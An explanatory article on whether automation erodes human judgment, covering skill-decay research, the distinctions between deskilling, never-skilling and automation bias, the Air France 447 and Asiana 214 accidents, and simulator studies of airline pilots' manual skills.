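# Automation and the loss of independent human judgment in aviation, medicine and military command

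## What the concern claims and how it can be tested

Automation means giving a machine work that a person used to do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and course. Hospital software marks suspicious spots on a scan, and military command systems sort radar tracks or propose targets. Some of these systems act by themselves while a person watches. Others are decision-support systems, which rank, recommend or draft decisions for a person to approve. Either way, the person usually also has to take over when the system fails or is unavailable.

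The concern that automation erodes human judgment combines two claims. The first is that automation raises assisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task with the system working. The second is that it lowers unaided performance, meaning how well the same person does the task without the system. Both can be true because assisted and unaided performance are measured by different tests. A driver who uses satellite navigation may reach more addresses on time every year while getting worse at finding the way without it. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of AI in office work, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) ask whether a company's teams would do as well as before if their AI assistant stopped working for a week. Productivity figures cannot show this because the company collects them while the assistant is running.

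A tool that improves people's performance while they use it does not necessarily weaken their performance without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) covering 79 and 54 classroom studies of calculators. Pupils who used calculators developed better problem-solving skills. The second claim, that unassisted performance declines, therefore needs its own evidence in each field.

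### Bainbridge's argument

The classic reason for expecting a loss comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper mainly covers chemical plants, power stations and similar industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

She starts with the designer, who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the system and stepping in when something goes wrong.

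Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. Bainbridge argued that after years of monitoring, the expert may handle the controls like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the instruments, because a strange response could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

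Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Many operators of the early 1980s had learned to do the work manually before automation arrived. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would have no chance to acquire.

The automatic system handles ordinary conditions, so operators mostly take over in abnormal ones, which demand more skill than average. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must act at once has no time to build that understanding. A simple plant can shut itself down while people think, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so the crew of Air France 447 had to take control immediately when the autopilot disconnected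 over the Atlantic in 2009.

Automation removed the routine work that gave operators the practice they need for rare, hard cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on operator training, because they give operators the least to do.

Bainbridge argued this in five pages, drawing on scattered studies and stories about industrial plants. She did not measure any operators before and after automation. Her case depends on unused skills fading enough to matter, and on operators getting no equivalent practice elsewhere. She acknowledged that the second condition might not hold where alarms go off all day, because operators there get plenty of experience.

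### How fast unused skills fade

Many studies have measured how skills fade without use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 data points from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it for a while and were then retested. It expressed each loss in standard deviations, which compare the loss with the usual spread of scores between people. The loss grew from 0.01 immediately after training to about 1.4 after more than a year without use.

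Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and by 0.75 on physical tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person after the gap would rank near the 13th percentile of freshly trained people on a cognitive task and near the 23rd on a physical one. Accuracy also declined much more than speed (1.00 against 0.32). These results are worrying for judgment, because it is cognitive and people mostly care about getting it right.

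These figures are rougher than they look, though. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reprints the full results, which include only three data points for gaps longer than a year, with a corrected average loss of 1.27. About half of the data come from gaps of a week or less, and 88% come from laboratories. The losses also don't grow steadily with the length of the gap, averaging 1.01 for gaps of one to seven days and 0.65 for gaps of one to three months. Part of the difference between cognitive and physical tasks may come from the scoring, since researchers scored 95 of the 109 cognitive data points on accuracy, compared with 50 of the 69 physical ones.

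Later reviews also find that skills fade without practice, but their estimates of the loss differ. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pools 111 results on workplace training, puts the average loss at only 0.38 and finds no clear linear link with the length of the gap. The much larger *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 457 reports, estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about six and a half months when measured by accuracy, and after 13 months when measured by speed. But it covers only skills with a physical component, so it does not show how fast pure judgment fades.

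There is a bigger difficulty in applying any of this to automation. Arthur and colleagues counted only studies in which people had not practised the skill at all during the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* also takes in some studies with occasional practice, but its estimates are still for skills that people seldom use. A pilot with an autopilot still lands aircraft, and a doctor with AI still looks at the screen. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, offers a way to write down this partial disuse. Let *c* be competence, defined as performance with the tool withdrawn, and let *x* be the share of the work that the person hands to the tool. Then:

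rate of change of *c* = *r*(1 − *x*)(*c*max − *c*) − *μxc*

The first term is practice, which raises competence towards a ceiling *c*max at a speed set by *r*. The second is fading, at a speed set by *μ*. If *x* stays fixed, competence settles at *r*(1 − *x*)*c*max / [*r*(1 − *x*) + *μx*]. Someone who keeps doing part of the work therefore keeps part of the skill, and how much depends on how fast practice builds it compared with how fast disuse erodes it. Krakauer bases the fading rate on the 1998 meta-analysis. That assumes a skill fades the same way when a person watches a machine do the task as when nobody does it, which is more or less the point in dispute.

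### Four problems that look alike

When a person working with a machine decides badly, lost skill is only one possible reason. People often lump it together with three others.

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A person loses, through lack of practice, a skill they once had | A pilot who used to fly by hand every day now mostly monitors, and flies a ragged manual approach |
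| Never-skilling | A person fails to acquire a skill because automation did the work during training | A trainee who has only read scans with AI markings cannot search an unmarked one |
| Automation bias | A person follows a machine's advice, or misses what it misses, when other evidence should have led to a different decision | A radiologist sees a shadow but lets it go because the software did not flag it |
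| Time pressure | The system raises the pace until a person has too little time per decision to use a skill they still have | An officer who could assess a target properly in half an hour gets two minutes |

Complacency, which is related to automation bias, means checking a usually reliable system less than its error rate warrants, such as when an operator stops looking at a gauge that has been right for years.

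Only deskilling and never-skilling involve a lack of ability. The radiologist and the officer in the table still have their skills but are not using them. Testers can tell these cases apart by giving the person ordinary work with the system switched off and enough time to do it. A good score suggests that the problem is reliance on the system or the pace of work. A poor score means the ability is missing, and earlier records can show whether the person ever had it.

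Deskilling and never-skilling need different remedies. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, attributes deskilling to disuse, so the natural remedy is to restore the lost practice. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator sessions if managers dismissed that idea. Never-skilling requires changing training so that learners do the task themselves before they rely on a machine. Classroom theory cannot replace this practice. Bainbridge thought people would neither understand nor remember much of it without practical exercises.

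Refresher courses would do little for a skilled radiologist who trusts the software too much, but features that force people to think before accepting a recommendation may help. Riva and colleagues describe experiments in which such features reduced over-reliance, although users liked them less. Complacency is harder to fix by urging people to pay attention, since even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge recommended alarms, and warned against staging fake failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Reducing time pressure requires giving each person fewer decisions or more time for each one.

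### Measuring whether people decide wisely

A broader form of the concern is that automation makes people less wise. Researchers can measure two parts of wisdom, but not wisdom as a whole.

One ability at stake is deciding well without the system. Researchers can test it by measuring how people perform unaided on realistic cases. These should preferably include unfamiliar cases, because a person can repeat a drilled routine long after losing the understanding behind it.

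The other is noticing when the system's advice is wrong. To test this, the examiner leaves the system on, mixes in cases where its advice is known to be false, and counts how often people reject the false advice. The examiner also has to count how often they accept good advice, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get full marks. Recording confidence is also useful, because people who get worse at this without becoming less confident would not know to ask for help. Tsim and colleagues cite work in which people became worse at detecting AI errors as they relied on AI more, while their confidence stayed the same.

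Although these measures leave out much of human judgment, such as choosing which problems deserve attention or weighing moral harm, they cover what a person must be able to do when automation fails.

### The test that would show a loss

The ideal study randomly assigns people to two groups. It measures one group before they get the system, while they use it and after it is removed. It follows the other group, who never get the system, over the same period.

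Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the central comparison a formal definition. Let *Y* be the quality of the outcome at time *t*. Their "skilling effect" is:

*λ* = average of [*Y* if assisted until *t*, then unassisted] − [*Y* if never assisted]

A negative skilling effect means that people who have lost the system now do worse than if they had never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call that deskilling, but without a starting score it could equally be never-skilling. In an invented example, experienced doctors find 70 of 100 abnormalities before the software arrives and 80 with it. A year later the hospital switches it off and they find 65, while colleagues who never had it find 72. The skilling effect is −7, and the fall from 70 to 65 shows that the doctors lost some skill. In a second invented example, trainees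 start at 40. Those who learned with the software reach 50 without it, and those who learned alone reach 65. The effect is −15, even though both groups improved.

A study that doesn't test people after the system is removed measures only their assisted performance. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that most large-scale data on AI use has this limitation, because the records cover millions of conversations but don't show what users can do alone. A study also needs to measure performance during use, so that any loss in unaided performance can be weighed against the benefit. Those measurements need repeating, because a system can become less helpful as people come to over-rely on it or begin to ignore it.

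Without a never-exposed group, anything else that changed in the meantime, such as busier clinics or different patients, could explain the result. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the Polish colonoscopy study, the best-known medical evidence for deskilling, had no such group. The paper also calls for a delayed test, since people who have just lost a tool may do badly because they are annoyed or out of rhythm. How fast the skill returns matters too. In the early typing and juggling experiments that Tatel reviews, people were rusty after months or years away but relearned faster than they had first learned. A hospital may be able to tolerate a week of rustiness, but a cockpit crew that has only a few minutes to respond cannot.

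Comparing heavy users with light users is no substitute for randomly assigning people to groups. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. The help may have made them worse at the puzzles, or weaker solvers may have asked for more help.

Very few studies meet the full standard. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a system. One common design switches the system on for some cases and off for others, with the same doctor handling both. If using the system has already weakened the doctor's unaided work, the unassisted cases give too low a baseline, and the software looks more useful than it is.

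They propose instead to assign some people to permanent assistance and some to none, and to stagger the dates on which the rest gain or lose it. The staggered removals show whether the loss grows with exposure. The drawback is that this design can require many participants. In their simulation of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the system's overall benefit more accurately than case-by-case switching when past exposure had a strong effect, and about 3,700 when the effect was weak.

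## Two airline accidents: Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Accident investigators cannot run such an experiment, because they study one crew on one flight and rarely know how well those pilots flew by hand years earlier. But flight recorders show, second by second, what pilots did when automation stopped doing part of its work. People arguing about deskilling often cite the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 and the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013.

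### Air France 447

Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, reconstructed its last minutes from recorders that searchers raised from the seabed almost two years after the crash. According to its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain left the cockpit for a rest at about 2:02 am, universal time, leaving two copilots in charge at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud.

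The aircraft measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, which are small forward-facing tubes. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which sets engine power.

Without reliable speeds, the flight-control computers also switched from "normal law", a mode that prevents the pilots' commands from causing a stall, to "alternate law", which lacked that protection. A stall happens when the wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The computers no longer corrected roll either, so the pilot had to keep the wings level himself.

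The copilot in the right-hand seat said, "I have the controls." The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved the stick almost from one stop to the other to level it. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed rapidly. BEA's simulation showed that if he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to one side but stayed near the same altitude.

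At 2:10:16 the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds". He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but his colleague didn't lower the nose enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again, at 223 knots.

The stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. Only lowering the nose could have prevented the stall, but the copilot applied full power and pulled the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, it was dropping at 10,000 feet per minute. None of the three men identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

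Neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. Both had practised responding to a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise was set just after take-off, with the aircraft's protections working and no alarms. Their stall practice consisted of basic training and one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the Airbus A320, in 1998 and 2004. Those sessions simulated flight at about 10,000 feet, and the pilots knew the stall warning was coming.

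They had few chances to practise at work either. The copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings. His colleague had made nine in 204 hours.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul carrying 291 passengers and 16 crew, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

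The captain flying the aircraft was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The runway's glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path, was out of service, so he had to judge the descent by eye. The NTSB noted that he had never done this outside a simulator, and quoted him as "stressed" about a visual approach with no glideslope. Judging the path without that guidance is harder to practise than moving the controls.

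About 14 nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was only slightly high. Air traffic control then told the crew to keep 180 knots until five miles out. The crew managed the descent badly and ended up well above the glidepath.

The next mistake involved the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed, often even while a pilot steers by hand. To descend faster, the captain selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change", which flies towards the altitude the crew has set. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The captain switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and no longer controls speed. Aerospace News reported that the captain did not know this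 had happened.

At about 500 feet the aircraft descended through the correct path at 1,200 feet per minute with its engines still at idle. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that some of the usual signs of a good approach were misleading at this point. The crew did not notice the speed falling. The instructor called "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots, and added power, but it was too late to climb away.

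### What kind of failure each one was

These accidents involved several different failures, and poor hand-flying was only one of them.

| Flight | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | The copilot pulled the nose up sharply and overcorrected the roll | Physical handling |
| Air France 447 | He may not have realised that the aircraft could now stall | Understanding the automation |
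| Air France 447 | The crew saw that the speeds were wrong but did not start the procedure for it | Diagnosis |
| Air France 447 | Nobody recognised the stall | Diagnosis |
| Asiana 214 | The crew let the aircraft get too high and then descended too fast | Physical handling |
| Asiana 214 | The captain did not know that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed | Understanding the automation |
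| Asiana 214 | The crew noticed the low speed too late | Diagnosis |

Few of these are clear cases of deskilling. The Air France copilots had never been taught to hand-fly at high altitude, so "never-skilling" describes that gap better. Deskilling is more plausible for stall recognition, since they had learned about stalls years earlier and rarely met one afterwards. But nobody had tested whether they could still recognise one without warning.

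On Flight 214, the late reaction to the falling speed looks more like complacency. The crew surely still knew how to read an airspeed display, but they were used to a system that kept the speed where they wanted it. They also managed the descent badly, perhaps because of too little practice at visual approaches. The available facts do not show whether the captain had once been better at them.

### What the investigators concluded

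The BEA traced the Air France accident to a sequence that began with the blocked probes and ended with the unrecognised stall. Its explanations included a lack of high-altitude training, poor teamwork after the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, and cockpit displays that did not show the crew what had failed. It did not conclude that years of using the autopilot had weakened the copilots' skills. It came closest to this in its analysis of simulator training, which it thought limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills".

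BEA also described a 2006 internal Air France safety review of incidents at the airline since 1985. The review found that long-haul pilots and pilots trained from scratch for the airline sometimes had weak flying skills. Deskilling could explain the weakness in long-haul pilots, who make few landings, while the weakness in newly trained pilots points to never-skilling. Because the review was based on incidents, it cannot show how common either problem was.

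The NTSB blamed the Asiana crew's mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. It said contributing factors included fatigue, inadequate training in visual approaches, and a complicated automatic system that Boeing and Asiana had not explained well enough.

The NTSB gave more weight to lack of practice than the BEA did. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and one of the NTSB's four recommendations to the airline was to allow more manual flying, in training and on ordinary flights, to improve pilots' proficiency. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". More manual flying would only partly fix that problem, because a pilot can fly well by hand without knowing what "hold"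 does.

AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) agreed with the NTSB's decision not to count the broken glideslope as a contributing factor. The outage removed the guidance for an automatic approach, but a qualified crew should be able to land without it. Code7700's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, written for pilots, argued that the NTSB had missed the influence of cockpit culture and a poor understanding of how to fly visual approaches in large aircraft. The point about visual approaches overlaps with the NTSB's own finding on training. Cockpit culture might explain why nobody spoke up sooner, but that is the commentator's judgment, not an official finding.

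### Whether the accidents show deskilling

Startle is a serious rival explanation for what happened on Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected suddenly after hours of quiet cruising, and BEA thought the shock helped explain the copilot's excessive first stick movements. Even a well-practised pilot may overreact when surprised. Startle is less convincing as the reason he kept pulling the nose up. BEA could only suggest possible reasons for that, including stress, a wish to climb out of the cloud and attention fixed on keeping the wings level.

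The crew also received confusing information in the cockpit. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Guidance bars on the main display, which show pilots where to point the nose, kept disappearing and coming back. When the stall warning began, the bars indicated that the copilot should raise the nose.

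The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft had slowed down. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled back and the warning stopped. By that stage it was probably too late to recover. This design fault cannot explain how the stall began, but it may help to explain why the captain, who came in partway through, did not recognise the stall.

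Comparing Air France 447 with similar flights helps to separate these explanations. BEA studied 13 other cases in which an A330 or the closely related A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but all the crews kept control and, apart from some deliberate descents, stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude.

Yet none of the 13 crews appears to have carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not identify the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and crews often thought it was false. So the poor diagnosis on Flight 447 was fairly typical, but the violent handling was not. If automation had left most A330 pilots unable to hold an aircraft steady, more of these flights would probably have gone badly.

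The comparison is limited because BEA chose the 13 cases for having enough data, and the airspeed problems in them were fairly short. Not all the other known cases were so smooth. On a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, and one pulled the stick all the way back. The nose reached 13 degrees, but they pushed it down when the stall warning sounded and stayed within 600 feet of their altitude. Their first reaction resembled the one on Flight 447, but they responded differently to the stall warning.

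The wider problem is that investigators start with a crash, so they study the crews who failed and miss the many who took over successfully. Even if every crashed crew flew badly by hand, that would not show that pilots in general had become worse.

### Flying became safer as automation spread

Airline accidents have become much rarer since the start of the jet age. The Flight Safety Foundation, using Boeing's data, puts the rate at more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the fatal accident rate for 2016–2025 was 60% lower than for the previous decade, while departures rose 22%.

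The latest figures from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, cover propeller-driven airliners as well as jets. They show one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. In 2025 there were 51 accidents of all kinds in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. None involved loss of control in flight, the category that includes Flight 447. The only earlier year without such an accident was 2020.

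The number of people killed on board can still rise sharply in a single year. It went from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, and 241 of the 2025 deaths came from one crash, Air India Flight 171. IATA includes that crash in its figures, but Boeing leaves it out because investigators had not yet determined the cause.

Some evidence links the improvement to automation more directly. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares generations of jets. The newest generation, which includes both the A330 and the 777, has computerised flight controls with built-in protections against stalls and other dangerous manoeuvres. Over ten years it had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the previous generation. However, Airbus leaves out Air India 171, which involved a newest-generation Boeing 787, and it has an interest in showing that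 its technology works. Newer jets also differ in other ways, such as their engines and the airlines that fly them. The steep fall of the 1960s came well before computerised flight controls, so automation cannot explain the whole trend.

Still, the figures are hard to square with the idea that automation has made airline flying more dangerous overall. They are compatible with pilots getting worse at flying without it. For accidents in which automation stops working and the crew fails to cope, the rate can be written as:

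accidents per million flights = takeovers per million flights × chance that the crew fails

As a hypothetical example, suppose crews once had to take over 100 times per million flights and failed 1% of the time, causing one accident per million flights. If better automation cut the takeovers to 10 but crews now failed 3% of the time, there would be 0.3 accidents per million flights. The accident rate would fall by 70% even though pilots had become three times as likely to fail when they had to take over. Researchers cannot detect that higher failure rate from accident rates alone, so they have tested pilots' hand-flying in simulators.

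## Airline pilots' flying skills: simulator tests and the rules that followed

In a simulator, researchers can switch off the automation, give every pilot the same problems and score how they respond. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes one of the most detailed of these tests, which Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues published in 2014. They wanted to know which flying skills pilots keep after years of working with automation.

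### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner's team recruited 16 working 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg by itself.

The pilots flew into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A copilot working for the researchers did routine jobs on request but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

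The researchers first tested hand-eye skills, meaning reading the instruments and moving the controls, at three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot and autothrottle flew the aircraft. At the middle level, the pilot steered by hand with the autothrottle and the flight director, which displays guidance bars, still on. At the lowest level, called "raw data", the pilot had no autopilot or flight director and had to work out each movement from the basic instruments. Pilots made an error if they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or let a course needle reach the end of its scale.

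Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying on raw data, yet most flew that way competently. During the arrival, they went off course on one of 48 assignments and missed the altitude on five. On autopilot, they never went off course and missed the altitude once. On the final approach, two pilots drifted off the descent path and one drifted off the runway's centreline. These pilots noticed quickly and broke off the approach.

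The pilots flew worst by hand during the missed approach, the busy minute or two when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments at one of the two hand-flown levels and two of 32 at the other. The published table and text are inconsistent about which level had the 12 misses.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate with paper charts and VORs, an older type of ground radio beacon. All 16 had trained thoroughly with these beacons, but none still practised with them. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, four failed to set the final approach course, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Seven misjudged the point at which to give up the approach. Four read an altitude off the chart and said it aloud but did not descend to it, and their errors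 averaged 4,686 feet. Only one pilot made none of these mistakes.

All but one of the pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next, tasks that the computer and its map display normally handle for them.

The last test was of diagnosis. Casner's team secretly disabled the system that warns crews about faulty instruments and then introduced three faults.

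| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

The airspeed fault resembled the one that began the Air France 447 accident. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stick shaker rattled the control column to warn of an approaching stall. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the rest had between four and 13. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling faults in their airline's refresher training did no better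 than the others. Casner's team suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

These results match those of a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position got significantly worse. The results also fit the meta-analysis in which people lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones.

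But Casner's pilots had not stopped flying, and nobody had tested them on these tasks earlier in their careers. Deskilling is a reasonable inference for beacon navigation, because they had all trained in it and then stopped using it. The inference is weaker for diagnosing puzzling instrument readings, because three of the 16 said they had never had much training in it, and others may never have been good at it.

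Casner argued that pilots keep these skills if they follow the flight in their heads while the computer navigates, and lose them if they let their minds wander. About every two minutes an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). With only 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A wandering mind can also cause mistakes directly, even in a pilot who has lost no skill.

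### Recent practice and handling

Two larger research projects concentrated on handling, and their results were less reassuring. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. He and three colleagues published the main results in a journal in 2010.

His task was harder than Casner's. The pilots had one engine out, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They followed the radio beams down towards a runway hidden by cloud and then had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner judged that 78% handled the aircraft as well as the airline wanted. He rated the other 22% tolerable but weaker, which on the rating scale meant not necessarily dangerous but not an example for others. A second examiner, from outside the airline, independently rated 16 of the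 flights and agreed on 15.

The pilots had flown an average of 25 flights in the previous month but only three long manual approaches. That recent practice affected their performance more than the hours they had hand-flown over their careers. It influenced how well they held their airspeed, among other things, and poor speed control has contributed to many accidents.

Pilots often choose whether to hand-fly, which complicates this comparison. Those who are good at it may do it more, so skill may lead to practice as well as result from it.

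Haslbeck and Hoermann reduced this problem in *Flying the Needles* (2016) by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. Their partner airline randomly selected 126 pilots from its short-haul Airbus A320 and long-haul A340 fleets. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, reported that the short-haul pilots made about 16 landings a month and the long-haul pilots two to four.

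Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet and no autopilot or flight director. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the radio beams than the short-haul pilots. Whether a pilot belonged to the long-haul or short-haul fleet predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school did. Long-haul first officers, who were 36 on average, also had more difficulty than short-haul first officers, so the gap was not confined to older captains.

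An earlier paper from the same group, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, gives the best idea of how badly the long-haul pilots flew. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, probably including many of the pilots in the later study. The captains' typical deviation from the beams was more than twice as large as the first officers'. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limit that applies in licence tests, so about a quarter of the captains would have failed a check on that approach.

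The aircraft may explain part of the difference. Every long-haul pilot flew an A340, which weighs more than four times as much as an A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledged they could not fully separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of practice. In the smaller study, the captains' latest simulator sessions had also focused more on decision-making, while the first officers had been practising manual flying.

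Some pilots also corrected every small deviation, while others accepted a steady offset, which took less effort. Long-haul pilots were more likely to accept an offset. Pilots who did so may still have been able to correct it, although the researchers had asked everyone to fly as accurately as possible.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots make few landings mainly because their flights are long, and short-haul pilots use autopilots too. The study is good evidence that handling gets worse when pilots get little practice, but weaker evidence of how much of that lack of practice is due to automation.

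In a 1995 simulator study by Patrick Veillette, as Haslbeck and colleagues describe it, airline pilots accustomed to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path than pilots who were not. Puentes, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, examined reports of poorly controlled approaches and found no significant difference between crews of traditional and advanced aircraft. But the reports were voluntary, so they are a poor guide to how often such approaches happen, and they can miss a loss of precision that never led to an incident.

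### How far the studies conflict

Casner's team concluded that control skills were "reasonably well-retained" without regular practice, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that they erode. Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring. Casner counted a course error only when the needle had reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every deviation. A long-haul pilot who kept drifting slightly off course during the approach would therefore have passed Casner's test but lowered the average in Haslbeck and Hoermann's.

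On the raw-data approach, two of Casner's 16 pilots lost the descent path even by his lenient standard. Seven of the 27 captains at Munich broke a stricter limit, so Casner's result is not obviously better. Casner himself wrote of "rustiness" and recommended more practice on raw data.

Unlike the other two projects, Casner's found no link between recent practice and handling, but a sample of 16 pilots, only two of whom ever practised on raw data, could hardly have revealed one. Ebbatson and Haslbeck had far more pilots and a wider range of practice, so their results deserve more weight on this point. Casner's pilots were also paid volunteers, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues avoided volunteers where they could because skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer.

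Neither of the larger projects can confirm or refute Casner's main finding, though, because neither tested whether pilots could navigate without a map or identify a faulty instrument. Ebbatson had interviewed expert pilots about the mental side of manual flying and wanted to test it fully, but he had too little simulator time for a complete descent and landing.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a more recent study of thinking skills, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), which put 24 pilots through a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. A third were flying regularly, a third had been away for six to 12 months and a third for one to two years. Knowledge of how the flight management computer and autopilot modes work seemed to fade more easily than knowledge of basic flight controls and engines. Gathering information, combining it and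 making estimates also seemed to suffer more than planning or communication.

Half the pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits. Those who had been away did no worse than the rest, so time off cannot explain every gap in skill. Each group had eight people, so the results are only suggestive. But pilots seem to forget how to use the computers as well, which complicates the usual picture of pilots who can run the computers but can't fly.

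Pilots may not notice if their flying skills decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They rated their own skills highly, but on every manoeuvre they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

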